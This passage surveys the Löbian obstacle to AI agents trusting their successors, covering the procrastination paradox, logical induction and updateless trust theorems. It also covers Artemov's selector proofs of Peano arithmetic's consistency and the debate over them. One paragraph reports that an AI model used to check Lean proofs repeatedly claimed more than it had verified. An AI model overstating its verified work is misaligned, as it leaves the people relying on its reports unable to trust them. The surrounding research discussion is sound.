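1. Argue in PA, and suppose that PA proves θ. Each T_n contains PA, so it proves that T_{n+1} is inconsistent. It also has the axiom that T_{n+1} is consistent. So every T_n is inconsistent, which is what θ asserts.
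2. PA therefore proves Pr_PA(θ) → θ, and by Löb's theorem it proves θ.
3. Each T_n then proves both that T_{n+1} is inconsistent and that it is consistent, so every T_n really is inconsistent.

The argument works for any sequence of extensions of PA if PA can prove that each theory in it proves the next one consistent. In a sequence of consistent extensions, each theory can therefore prove the next one consistent only if PA cannot prove that they all do.

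Yudkowsky and Herreshoff meet this condition by guarding each axiom. Let ψ(n) be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF". T_n adds to T the schema

ψ(n) → (Pr_{T_{n+1}}(φ) → φ).

For each ordinary number n, T proves ψ(n) by calculation, so T_n trusts T_{n+1} completely. But if T is PA, it does not prove ψ(n) for all n at once, since that would prove ZF consistent.

To see that T₀ is consistent, suppose it proved 0=1. The proof would have to use a false instance of the schema, in which T₁ proves some false sentence. T₁'s proof of that sentence would also have to use a false instance, and so on down the sequence. An instance can be false only if its guard ψ(n) is true, so every ψ(n) would be true. PA with a truth predicate can carry out this argument, so if T₀ were inconsistent, PA with a truth predicate would prove ZF consistent. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's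 second incompleteness theorem rules out if ZF is consistent.

The drawback is that T₀ proves ZF inconsistent. If one added Con(ZF) to every theory in the sequence, PA could prove that each enlarged theory proves the next one consistent, and by the Löbian argument the enlarged theories would all be inconsistent. So each T_n refutes Con(ZF). An agent using T₀ can approve a successor, but it is also certain that ZF is inconsistent, which almost every mathematician believes to be false.

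### The procrastination paradox

A different choice of guard would not have saved the theories from proving something false. Yudkowsky described the reason as the procrastination paradox. Imagine an endless line of agents whose goal is that one of them should press a button. Each would rather leave this to a successor, and does so if it can prove that some later agent will press. As an idealisation, agent n presses exactly when T_n has no proof of L_n, the sentence "some agent after the nth presses". If each theory trusts the next, T_n proves L_n:

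1. If agent n + 1 presses, then L_n is true.
2. If agent n + 1 does not press, then T_{n+1} proves L_{n+1}. T_n trusts this proof, so some agent after agent n + 1 presses, and L_n is true again.

Every agent has such a proof and leaves the button alone. Nobody ever presses it, so every L_n is false. The same thing happens if all the agents use a single theory that trusts itself. (The agents with the parameter κ escape if their goal is a press no more than κ steps from now. An agent that waits must allow for κ being 0, when only a press by the agent itself would be in time.)

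"Agent n + 1 presses" is a Π1 sentence, because it means that no proof exists, so L_n is Σ2. The story therefore shows that if every theory in a computable sequence of extensions of PA proves that the next theory's Σ2 theorems are true, then some of those theories prove false sentences.

Trust in consistency alone is compatible with soundness. Benja Fallenstein, also of MIRI, showed in 2013 that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next consistent. Such a sequence can be built from repeated consistency statements. Let Con¹(PA) be Con(PA), let Con²(PA) be Con(PA + Con(PA)), and so on, and count Con^k(PA) as trivially true when k is 0 or less. T_n adds to PA the axiom

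"if m is the smallest code of a contradiction in ZF, then Con^(m−n)(PA)".

If ZF is consistent, each of these axioms is true, and T_n proves Con(T_{n+1}) by cases:

1. Suppose ZF is consistent. ZF proves every axiom of T_{n+1}, so T_{n+1} is consistent too.
2. Suppose it is not, and let m be the smallest code of a contradiction. PA can check the numbers up to n, so m is greater than n. The axiom of T_n then gives Con^(m−n)(PA), which means that PA is consistent with Con^(m−n−1)(PA). For this m, the latter is the axiom that T_{n+1} adds. So T_{n+1} is consistent.

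Every theory in this sequence contains PA, so the agents' mathematics never becomes weaker than PA. For the pump, where the goal is that something never happens, the agents only need to trust that a successor's theory is consistent. That is not enough for them to rely on a successor's promise to press a button. PA cannot prove that the line of approvals goes on forever, because the theories would then be inconsistent.

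Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved that no infinite sequence of theories, even an uncomputable one, exists for one stronger kind of trust. Their theories extend ACA0, and each proves that the next theory's Π¹₁ theorems are true. A Π¹₁ theorem has the form "for every set of numbers X, ...", where the rest quantifies only over numbers. Let D be the statement that there is an infinite sequence of this kind whose first theory, T₀, has only true Π¹₁ theorems. If D is true, T₀ cannot refute it. T₀ proves that T₁'s Π¹₁ theorems are true, so to refute D it would have to prove that no set codes a suitable sequence starting with T₁. That would be a false Π¹₁ theorem, because the rest of the original sequence is coded by such a set. So T₀ is consistent with D, and since T₀ extends ACA0, ACA0 + D is consistent too. This argument can be carried out in ACA0 + D, which therefore proves its own consistency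 and, by Gödel's theorem, is inconsistent.

### Assertible instead of true

The mathematician Nik Weaver proposed a change of logic in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (2013). He added to PA a predicate meaning "assertible". If φ holds, then φ is assertible, and whatever follows from assertible sentences is assertible. His systems can then prove that all their theorems are assertible. He uses this predicate to state the conditions under which an agent may act.

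The logic for the new predicate is intuitionistic, so it does not assume "φ or not φ" for every φ. Some sentence K is equivalent to "K is not assertible". If K held, it would be assertible, which contradicts K. So the system refutes K. In ordinary logic it would follow that K is assertible. But the negation of K is also assertible, so 0=1 would be too, and then so would every sentence. Intuitionistic logic blocks the step from "it is false that K is not assertible" to "K is assertible".

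The system has no general rule for inferring φ from "φ is assertible", and Löb's proof, which is valid in intuitionistic logic, shows that it cannot have one. So a parent that learns that its successor's pump setting is assertibly safe has not proved that the pressure will stay within the limit. It must also believe that what is assertible about pumps is true, which is the belief it lacked to begin with.

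### Proofs of limited length

A real successor has limited time, so it might consider only proofs of at most k symbols. For any particular k and φ, PA proves "if PA has a proof of φ with at most k symbols, then φ" by checking every candidate proof. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with k, and a parent that checks them all has already done the search it meant to leave to its successor.

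Andrew Critch proved that no general argument can replace this search. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states his theorem for a system S that extends PA and writes numbers in binary. Let φ(k) be a formula about the number k. Suppose S has a single general proof that, for every k above some bound, if φ(k) has a proof of length at most k, then φ(k) is true. Then for every sufficiently large k, S has a proof of φ(k) of length at most k. So a parent with a general reason to trust its successor's proofs of φ(k) could have found a proof itself with the same resources.

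The same theorem has made cooperation possible between programs that can read each other's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. DupocBot(k) is a program that cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, φ(k) is the statement that both cooperate. If φ(k) has a short enough proof, each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. S can verify this for all large k, so by Critch's theorem the proof exists and the programs cooperate. *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since checked Löbian cooperation by machine.

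Löb's theorem helps here because finding the proof makes its conclusion true, whereas a successor's proof that setting 9 is safe has no effect on the pump.

### Whether trust has to be proof

In an online discussion, one writer argued that the obstacle rests on a mistake about trust. An agent that acts on its reasoning in T must already believe that what T proves is true of the world. This belief is about how T's symbols relate to the things they stand for, so T should not be expected to prove it. The agent holds the belief anyway, and it applies to every proof in T, including a successor's.

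A critic asked what such an agent would do differently. If it can use its belief that T is sound in its decisions, it is in effect reasoning in a stronger theory, T′, which adds that belief to T as an axiom. It can then approve successors that use T, but not successors that use T′ as it does. If the belief is instead "T together with this belief is sound", adding it to T makes the theory inconsistent. If the agent cannot use the belief in its decisions, it behaves exactly like the agents of 2013.

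The writer answered that the successor need not believe anything, because the parent needs only proofs from it. The successor could even use an inconsistent theory internally, as long as it handed over only valid proofs in T. This is right for a successor that only supplies proofs. But a successor that must decide whether to build its own successor needs the belief as much as its parent did, so the critic's objection still applies in that case.

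Another commenter thought it might be enough for the parent to prove "if my own decisions are reliable, so are my successor's". How much this guarantees depends on what "reliable" means. PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA). An agent that required only relative consistency could therefore approve a successor that believes PA is inconsistent. This successor would be harmless at the pump, because its theory proves no Π1 sentence that PA does not prove. But it would confidently predict that a computer searching for a contradiction in PA will find one. Even with a better standard of reliability, an agent that hands its task to any successor as reliable as itself can fall into the procrastination paradox.

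People also disagree about whether the obstacle matters in practice. One participant in a related discussion imagined a human mind running on a computer and modifying itself a billion times. He knew of no way other than formally verified proof to be confident enough in most of the changes, but said a convincing case for ordinary reasoning would change his view of the obstacle's importance. A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski's November 2024 post recruiting researchers on tiling, proposed avoiding the obstacle by keeping one level of the learning algorithm fixed while the rest of the system becomes more capable.

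### Probability in place of proof

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for agents who reason with probabilities. The proof breaks down because it depends on D2, which has no exact counterpart for probabilities. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.9 to both φ → ψ and φ can be sure only that ψ has a probability of at least 0.8, and each further inference can lower this bound. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probabilistic reflection as a partial way around the obstacle, and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

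Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Logical Induction* (2016). A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and revises them day by day as it computes more. The probabilities can be thought of as market prices, where a share in φ pays 1 if φ turns out to be true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits in this market while risking only a limited amount.

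The self-trust theorem for logical inductors compares the probability an inductor assigns to φ today with the one it will assign on some later day. Roughly, today's probability of φ, given that the later probability will be above p, is at least about p. If today's prices were inconsistent with what they implied about tomorrow's, a trader could profit by buying shares in φ when they were underpriced. The inequality becomes exact only in the limit. The theorem also replaces the condition "above p" with a sliding scale, because a sharp threshold would allow sentences such as "tomorrow's probability of this sentence will be below p".

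A logical inductor can rely on conclusions it has not reached yet, which an agent in the 2013 model cannot do. Even so, an inductor that learns the theorems of PA does not become certain that PA is consistent. Its probability for each sentence Con(PA|n) approaches 1, because PA proves each one. Its probability for Con(PA) approaches a limit strictly between 0 and 1, as does its probability for every other sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes.

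The theorem also leaves out much that an agent would need. It sets no limit on how far off the probabilities can be on any particular day, and Demski and colleagues point out that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. It covers the inductor's own later beliefs but not those of a successor with a different design. It also covers only beliefs, and somebody still has to choose a setting for the pump.

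### Successors that maximise expected utility

Demski and colleagues define trust in terms of preference instead of proof. An earlier agent trusts a later one if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify the later agent. They study this kind of trust in updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before its latest observation. In the version they call UDT 1.0, the agent considers one choice at a time.

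Such an agent can have good reason to modify itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice. Its memory of the first press is erased before the second, but it is then told that it is making the second press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. On either press, if it expects the other to be red, its better choice is red, so it can end up with $5. It would do better to modify itself so that it presses green both times.

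A tiling theorem therefore has to exclude such coordination problems. The main theorem in *Understanding Trust* shows that, on five assumptions, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers an act of self-modification:

- Each self-modification changes exactly one other choice and cannot force further modifications.
- The world responds to what the agent does, and neither rewards nor punishes self-modification as such.
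- The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, though not which actions this will lead to.
- The later action that looks best by itself also belongs to the best pair of a current and a later action.
- The agent expects at least as much from leaving the later choice to its own procedure as from the best pair of actions.

The proof starts with an arbitrary act of self-modification. By the second assumption, this act is worth the same as pretending to make the modification and then taking the action it would have forced. Doing that is worth no more than the best pair of actions, which by the last assumption is worth no more than leaving the later choice alone. The other assumptions ensure that the agent will use the procedure it relies on here.

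The argument depends mostly on the last assumption, which they call Faith in Joint Argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and admit that it comes close to violating the Vingean principle. It plays much the same role as the missing reflection axiom in the logical model, since the agent assumes that its later reasoning will turn out well. No version of Löb's theorem makes the assumption contradictory, but the agent has not derived it from anything. They hope to replace it by building the agent on logical induction, which in its present form does not support a suitable version of updateless decision theory. In 2023, Demski and Martín Soto added conditions that allow one to be defined, but their work did not yield a tiling theorem.

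An unsigned and unreviewed follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption. If the agent overrates the best pair by at most ε compared with its own later choice, then self-modification looks better by at most ε, because the other steps of the proof do not increase the error. For a learning agent that meets certain further conditions, the average error tends to zero. One condition is that the agent's present choice carries no information about its later one, and the note proposes ways to remove this condition.

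*What comes with cheap math*, a 2026 post, reports a project on trust between logical inductors, specifically when one that represents human inquiry can justifiably defer to one that represents an improving AI. The post's author and Anson Berns worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model made by Anthropic, and had it verify results in the proof checker Lean. Several times they found large gaps between what the model claimed and what it had verified. When he published the post, the author had not yet read the Lean proofs or theorem statements. He adds that the setup ignores updatelessness and self-fulfilling predictions.

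## Selector proofs and the claim that Peano arithmetic proves its own consistency (2019 onward)

The agents of 2013 ran into difficulties because a consistent theory that contains PA cannot prove its own consistency sentence. Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, accepts this theorem but denies that it makes consistency unprovable. In *The Provability of Consistency* and several later papers, he argues that PA's consistency sentence, Con(PA), is stronger than the statement that PA is consistent, and that PA can prove the weaker statement.

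### Consistency as a series of sentences

Let C(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of 0=1 in PA", so that Con(PA) is ∀xC(x). A derivation is a finite object, and its code is an ordinary number. Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, therefore equates the consistency of PA with the series

C(0), C(1), C(2), ...

In a model of PA where ∀xC(x) is false, C(x) fails only for nonstandard numbers, which do not code any derivation that someone could write out. Artemov concludes that ∀xC(x) is stronger than consistency. He calls it a "strengthening fallacy" to infer from the unprovability of ∀xC(x) that PA cannot prove its own consistency.

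If PA is consistent, it proves each C(n) by calculation. Artemov doesn't count these infinitely many calculations as a proof of the series. He asks for a selector proof, which has two finite parts:

- The selector is a computable procedure s that, given n, returns the code of a PA proof of the nth sentence.
- The verifier is a proof in PA that s succeeds for every n. For the series above, it proves ∀x Prf_PA(s(x), C(x)).

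Textbooks contain many arguments of this form. Complete induction, for example, is the principle that if a formula ψ holds of a number whenever it holds of all smaller numbers, then ψ holds of every number. PA proves this for each ψ by applying ordinary induction to "ψ holds of every number below x". No single sentence of PA covers every ψ, so the textbook proof is a method for turning any ψ into a PA proof of complete induction for ψ. Artemov finds the same pattern in Hilbert's method for proving consistency. Hilbert wanted a procedure that transforms any derivation into one that plainly does not end in a contradiction, together with a proof that the procedure always succeeds.

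A short example of a selector proof uses the theory PA^ω, which adds to PA the axioms Con(PA), Con(PA + Con(PA)) and so on. Any derivation in PA^ω uses only finitely many of these axioms, and the next axiom in the sequence implies that the derivation does not end in 0=1. In 2021 the computer scientist Moshe Vardi asked Artemov what was wrong with this as a proof, in PA^ω, that PA^ω is consistent. Artemov replied that it was a perfectly good selector proof. It does not prove the sentence Con(PA^ω), since Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof in PA^ω.

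### The selector for PA

Given a number d, the selector first checks whether d codes a derivation in PA. If not, the check itself becomes a PA proof of C(d). If d does code a derivation, the selector writes a PA proof as follows:

1. It finds a number n such that every formula in the derivation has complexity at most n.
2. It writes out the partial truth definition Tr_n.
3. It goes through the derivation and proves that each line is true according to Tr_n. If the line is an axiom, PA proves the axiom and the biconditional that connects it with Tr_n. If the line follows from earlier ones, PA uses the law that the rule in question preserves truth.
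4. It adds PA's proof of ¬Tr_n(0=1) and concludes that 0=1 is not a line of the derivation.

For example, one derivation starts from the axiom ∀x(x + 0 = x), adds the logical truth ∀x(x + 0 = x) → 0 + 0 = 0, and ends with 0 + 0 = 0. Its formulas have complexity at most 1. PA proves that the first two lines are true according to Tr_1, and then that the third is true by the law for modus ponens. Since 0=1 is not true according to Tr_1, it is not among the three lines. Reading the lines would also show this, but the selector's argument does not depend on what the last line is.

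Choosing a new truth definition for each derivation did not prove Con(A), because that would have needed a formula Tr(n, x) with n as a variable. When logicians debated Artemov's paper on the Foundations of Mathematics (FOM) mailing list, Heck (2019), in *Provability of Consistency*, objected that the argument fails in PA for this reason. The selector avoids the problem because it only has to write out Tr_n for the given n. PA proves that this procedure always produces a correct proof, which is a fact about symbols and requires no truth definition with variable n. Heck wrote a week later that they might have misinterpreted Artemov.

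The verifier proves that s(x) codes a proof of C(x) for every x. For a particular n, the selector returns a particular number m, so PA proves that m codes a proof of C(n). For each number m and sentence φ, PA also proves "if m codes a proof of φ, then φ", a principle known as explicit reflection. PA therefore proves C(n). According to Artemov, Gödel noticed in 1938 that explicit reflection is provable, but his remarks were not published until 1995, by which time others had found the result independently.

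It matters that the selector returns a particular number, because a theory can prove "there is a proof of φ" without proving φ. Let U again be PA + ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, U proves "there is a proof of 0=1 in U" but does not prove 0=1. This cannot happen with a selector. If m did not code a proof of C(n), PA would refute the claim that it does. Since PA also proves that claim, PA would be inconsistent and would prove C(n) anyway.

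Selector proofs therefore add no theorems to PA. A rule that inferred ∀xF(x) from a selector proof of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on would add theorems, including Con(PA), but Artemov does not use such a rule.

### Compact and non-compact proofs

A selector proof is compact if PA can verify that all the selected proofs use axioms from a single finite part W of PA. Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, proved that the series F(0), F(1), F(2), ... has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves ∀xF(x):

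1. Suppose there is a compact selector proof. Then PA proves that W proves F(x) for every x. PA also proves uniform reflection for W, as it does for each of its finite parts, and so it proves ∀xF(x).
2. Suppose PA proves ∀xF(x). The proof uses only finitely many axioms, and from these one can derive each F(n) by adding a line.

The proof of step 1 uses the same facts that make PA reflexive. If PA is consistent, it does not prove ∀xC(x), so it has no compact selector proof of its own consistency. Lev Beklemishev had asked exactly which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem excludes, and Artemov takes this to show that it excludes the compact ones. In Artemov's own proof, derivations with more complex formulas need more complex truth definitions, and so more and more of PA's induction axioms.

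Other well-known statements also have selector proofs in PA but no ordinary ones. Two examples are that every strategy beats every hydra and that the fast-growing function F_ε0 has a value at every number. But Gadsby shows that PA has no selector proof that F_ε0(F_ε0(n)) has a value for every n.

He locates the limit exactly using the ω-rule, which has one premise for each number and which Feferman simulated in his completeness theorem. Proofs with this rule are infinite trees whose heights are ordinals. PA proves a sentence exactly when it can verify such a proof of height less than ε0. A formula F(x) has a selector proof exactly when PA can verify such a proof of ∀xF(x) of height at most ε0. The selector supplies a proof of height less than ε0 for each instance, and one application of the ω-rule would join these into a proof of ∀xF(x).

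### A selector that works for every theory

Artemov's definition also allows a much simpler selector. Given x, the selector checks whether x codes a proof of 0=1 in PA. If it does not, the selector turns that calculation into a PA proof of C(x). If it does, PA is inconsistent and proves everything, so the selector extends the proof coded by x to a proof of C(x). PA can verify that the selector always produces a proof of C(x).

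The simple selector uses no truth definitions and nothing specific to PA. Grobner gives it for any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms that contains elementary arithmetic, and his proof does not require the theory to be consistent. Heck's *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019) uses the same argument by cases to show that, for every T that contains Robinson arithmetic, including the inconsistent theory PA + 0=1, IΣ1 proves "for every n, T proves that n is not a proof of 0=1".

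Artemov replied that Heck had analysed a notion that Artemov had rejected because it requires only that proofs exist and does not specify a selector. Heck answered that the informal proof in Artemov's paper is nonetheless a proof of exactly that existence claim. The difference between the two versions matters less than Artemov suggests because, as Gadsby points out, if PA proves that every member of a series has a proof, a procedure that searches for the proofs is already a selector (provided that PA proves no false Σ1 sentences).

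Gadsby's main theorem on consistency generalises the argument by cases. Suppose T extends PA, PA verifies the selector, and W is any theory with mechanically recognisable axioms. Then T has a selector proof of the consistency of W exactly when PA proves

Con(T) → Con(W).

1. Suppose PA proves this conditional, and argue in PA about an arbitrary x. If x does not code a contradiction in W, T can confirm this by calculation. If x does code one, then W is inconsistent, so T is too, and T proves everything, including that x codes no contradiction.
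2. Conversely, suppose T proves for every x that x codes no contradiction in W. If T is consistent, this is true for every x, because T could otherwise prove the opposite by calculation.

Gadsby credits the result to Aleksandar Ignjatović, who published work on Hilbert's programme and the ω-rule in 1994. When W and T are the same theory, the conditional is trivial, so every extension of PA with mechanically recognisable axioms has a selector proof of its own consistency. These extensions include U, even though U proves its own inconsistency.

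When T is PA, the theorem implies that PA has a selector proof of the consistency of U, because PA proves that if PA is consistent, so is U. But PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). If it had one, PA would prove Con(PA) → Con(PA + Con(PA)), and PA + Con(PA) would then prove its own consistency. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in February 2019. The result is odd because, if PA is sound, the axiom that U adds to PA is false, while Con(PA) is true.

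Selector proofs can certify the consistency of some true extensions of PA. For example, PA has a selector proof of the consistency of PA plus the slow consistency sentence, and Freund and Pakhomov's work on slow consistency in effect used one. Selectors for selectors do not extend what can be proved this way. Suppose one procedure produces proofs that another procedure's outputs are proofs of F(x). Adding the right instance of explicit reflection to each of the first procedure's proofs gives a proof of F(x) itself, so an ordinary selector would have been enough.

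### The demand for a natural proof

In his 2024 paper, Artemov grants that the simple selector proves the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ... but denies that it proves PA consistent. If x coded a contradiction, the selector would return what he calls a fake proof. He therefore requires the formal selector proof to come from a sound informal argument that a given derivation does not end in 0=1. His own selector meets this requirement, because the informal argument shows that every line of the derivation is true.

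Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, adds that his opponents need informal judgement too. PA proves Rosser's consistency sentence, and logicians set it aside because it does not express consistency in the natural way. This is a fair reply to anyone who objects to informal judgement as such. But the two cases differ, because PA proves Rosser's sentence and not Con(PA), whereas the simple selector and Artemov's selector prove the same sentences and PA verifies both.

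The natural construction also fails to distinguish consistent theories from inconsistent ones. Artemov extends it to every theory T in the language of arithmetic that contains PA. If T is PA + 0=1 and the derivation is the single line 0=1, then T proves that this line is true according to Tr_0, since the line is an axiom. T also proves ¬Tr_0(0=1), and so proves that 0=1 is not a line of the derivation. Each step follows the construction, and PA can verify that the construction always yields a proof in T. The selector proof for PA + 0=1 would therefore pass the same check as the one for PA, which Artemov describes as a finite certificate that anyone can check instead of having to trust infinitely many derivations.

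Artemov answers that the informal proof is what convinces us, and that it fails for an inconsistent theory. Formalising it in PA only confirms that it uses no assumptions from outside PA. This position is coherent, but it means that the proof convinces only someone who already believes the axioms. The same is true of the ordinary argument that PA is consistent because its axioms are true. Artemov acknowledges this for extensions T of PA, where the value of the proof "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself".

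Grobner draws the line somewhat differently, by distinguishing three kinds of uniformity that a consistency proof for T can have:

- A single procedure produces a T-proof of every sentence in the series. The simple selector does this.
- A single procedure finds the finite part of T that a given derivation uses, takes a T-proof that this part is consistent, and concludes that the derivation does not end in 0=1.
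- T proves the single sentence Con(T).

Gödel's theorem excludes only the last of these. Grobner counts the procedure that uses finite parts as a genuine consistency check, and shows that it is available for PA, ZF and their extensions in the same languages. Unlike the simple selector, it gives a reason why the derivation is harmless. But it also works for inconsistent extensions of PA, since they are reflexive too, so by itself it is no better evidence of consistency than the simple selector. Grobner says that selector proofs do not lead from "T proves φ" to φ in general.

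Truth definitions also give short proofs, an advantage that does not depend on anyone's judgement of what is natural. Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that they yield PA proofs of "no proof with at most n symbols derives 0=1 from PA" whose length is polynomial in n. Freund and Pakhomov later proved a similar result for slow consistency. Grobner remarks that Pudlák's theorem already implies that the selectors exist. Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, likewise objected at the start of the FOM debate that such results were well known, and said he saw no new philosophical insight in them.

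### Whether the series says that PA is consistent

Another disputed question is whether the series C(0), C(1), C(2), ... is a better statement of consistency than ∀xC(x). Artemov (2025) argues in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that it is, because "for every natural number" in ordinary mathematics covers only 0, 1, 2 and so on, whereas the range of ∀x depends on the model.

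If this argument were right, ∀x(0 + x = x) would not express that adding any natural number to 0 gives that number, since it also has nonstandard instances in some models. Yet that is how the sentence is normally read. Read as a statement about the natural numbers, ∀xC(x) is true exactly when no derivation in PA ends in 0=1. Nonstandard models explain why PA cannot prove this sentence, but they do not change its meaning under that reading. The argument would also apply to the verifier, which is itself a sentence that begins with ∀x and whose proof in PA covers nonstandard numbers. Complete induction is different because no single sentence of PA expresses it, so there is no such sentence for a selector proof to leave unproved.

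Artemov's 2025 paper uses a truth definition to formalise the statement "every sentence in the series is true" in PA, and shows that PA proves this statement equivalent to Con(PA). PA therefore does not prove the statement, even though it proves each sentence in the series and adding them all as axioms would give nothing new. A selector proof establishes something in between, that every sentence in the series is provable. Explicit reflection derives truth from provability for only one sentence at a time, so it yields the same series again.

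Chow raised a different worry on the FOM list. He quoted Artemov as writing that a scheme is finitarily provable if each of its instances is. On that definition, any proof of Goldbach's conjecture, by whatever means, would show that it is finitarily provable, since PA can check each even number by calculation. The verifier removes this problem, as Heck acknowledged, because PA may prove every instance of a statement without proving that it proves them all. Gadsby's theorem on decidable formulas implies that PA has a selector proof of Goldbach's conjecture if and only if PA proves that the conjecture follows from Con(PA).

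### What Hilbert wanted from a consistency proof

Freund argued in *Provability of Consistency* (FOM list, 25 March 2019) that Hilbert's programme was less about consistency than about the truth of Π1 statements. Hilbert wanted to use strong theories to prove statements like Goldbach's conjecture and be sure the results were true. Con(PA) provides this assurance because, if PA proved Goldbach's conjecture, a counterexample would make PA inconsistent.

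The separate sentences C(n) are not enough for this argument. For any particular even number k, one can compute the code d of the contradiction that would follow if k were a counterexample, and C(d) then rules k out. But PA cannot conclude from these separate cases that there is no counterexample. In a model of PA the counterexample may be nonstandard, and the contradiction it leads to then has a nonstandard code, while the series includes C(n) only for standard n.

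Artemov called Freund's post "mathematically correct, but not quite relevant", because he had set out to prove consistency in Hilbert's sense and had done so. He could have added that the principle "if n codes a proof of φ, then φ", taken as a series over all n and φ, also has a selector proof in PA. So PA proves the reliability of its Π1 theorems in the same sense that it proves its own consistency. Whether that is what Hilbert wanted again depends on whether a series can replace a general statement.

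Freund's other objection does not depend on this. Hilbert hoped to justify a strong theory using a weaker one. Let T be a theory weaker than PA whose consistency PA proves, such as IΣ1. Con(T) is then a Π1 theorem of PA that T does not prove. If T could show that PA's Π1 theorems are true, it could check PA's proof of Con(T) and conclude Con(T), which is impossible. The argument uses Con(T) only as a Π1 sentence about numbers, so it holds whether or not Con(T) is the right way to express consistency. A selector proof for PA carried out in PA itself does not remove this obstacle.

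### Artemov's claim about AI

In his 2026 paper, Artemov claims that his result removes a "perceived logical barrier" to theorem provers and AI systems that verify themselves, so that the challenge of safe AI becomes one of engineering, alignment and formal verification. He also uses the result to dispute an argument by the philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who held that human minds surpass any consistent machine because the machine cannot establish its own consistency. Artemov replies that a machine can establish its own consistency with a selector proof.

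The claim holds for proofs that already exist. If a machine has a PA proof of φ with code m, it can check the proof, and explicit reflection gives φ. Gödel's theorem never ruled this out. It also adds little, since the PA proof already establishes φ.

A parent that must approve a successor is in a different position, because the successor has not found its proofs yet. In the pump example, the parent needs the general statement "for every b and every x, if x codes a proof of Safe(b), then Safe(b)". Explicit reflection gives each instance, and the selector proof shows that PA proves them all. To infer the general statement from this, the parent would have to assume that what PA proves is true, which is the Löbian obstacle again. If the parent instead waited to check each proof the successor found, it would be supervising every choice rather than delegating.

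One could adopt a new rule that lets agents act on selector proofs as well as ordinary ones. If the goal is a Π1 statement, as it is for a pump that a computer can simulate, Gadsby's theorem implies that an agent with this rule can act on exactly what follows from PA + Con(PA). It can therefore approve a successor that acts only on ordinary PA proofs, since Con(PA) guarantees that the Π1 statements PA proves are true. But it cannot in general approve a successor that also follows the new rule, so the rule gains only one generation. Approving such a successor would require a selector proof that PA + Con(PA) is consistent, and Kurahashi and Sinclaire showed that there is none.

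For the same reason, it is doubtful that selector proofs do away with what Artemov calls "reflection towers", in which each theory needs a stronger one to prove it consistent. They do so only for someone who wants no more than the series of sentences for the theory in use. Anyone who relies on the general conclusion is in effect already using Con(PA), and must then ask whether PA + Con(PA) is consistent.

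### Theories that prove their own consistency sentence

Some theories do prove the single sentence that states their own consistency. Gödel's second theorem does not apply to them because they lack something its proof requires.

Dan Willard has studied theories of arithmetic that replace addition and multiplication with subtraction and division, which never give a result larger than their inputs. Such a theory can still express that z is the sum of x and y as z − y = x (for z at least as large as y), but it need not prove that any two numbers have a sum or a product. Gödel's argument relies on operations that produce larger numbers, because the code of a formula or proof is usually much larger than the codes of its parts. In 2001 Willard showed that theories of this kind can prove that no proof without cuts leads to a contradiction, as long as they do not prove that products always exist.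 If they also do not prove that sums always exist, they can prove the same for ordinary proofs with modus ponens.

Willard gives each of his systems an axiom that the system is consistent, using the diagonal construction so that the axiom covers the whole system, including itself. The difficult part is to prove from outside that the system with this axiom is consistent. The proof inside the system only quotes the axiom, so a doubter would learn nothing from it.

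Fedor Pakhomov found a more natural example in 2019, a weak theory of finite sets that has no axiom about its own consistency. For each particular finite set built up from the empty set, the theory proves that the set exists. It therefore proves that 0, 1, 2 and each further number exists. But every finite list of its axioms has a finite model, which contains a largest number, so the theory cannot prove that there is no largest number, a simple consequence of PA. It also cannot interpret Robinson arithmetic, so Pudlák's strong form of Gödel's theorem does not apply to it. Pakhomov showed that the theory proves its own consistency for ordinary proofs.

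Bryan Ford's Reflective Grounded Arithmetic (2026) changes the logic instead. It is paracomplete, meaning it does not assume "φ or not φ" for every sentence φ. According to Artemov, Ford derives a single consistency sentence by adding a rule of inference that makes the system strictly stronger.
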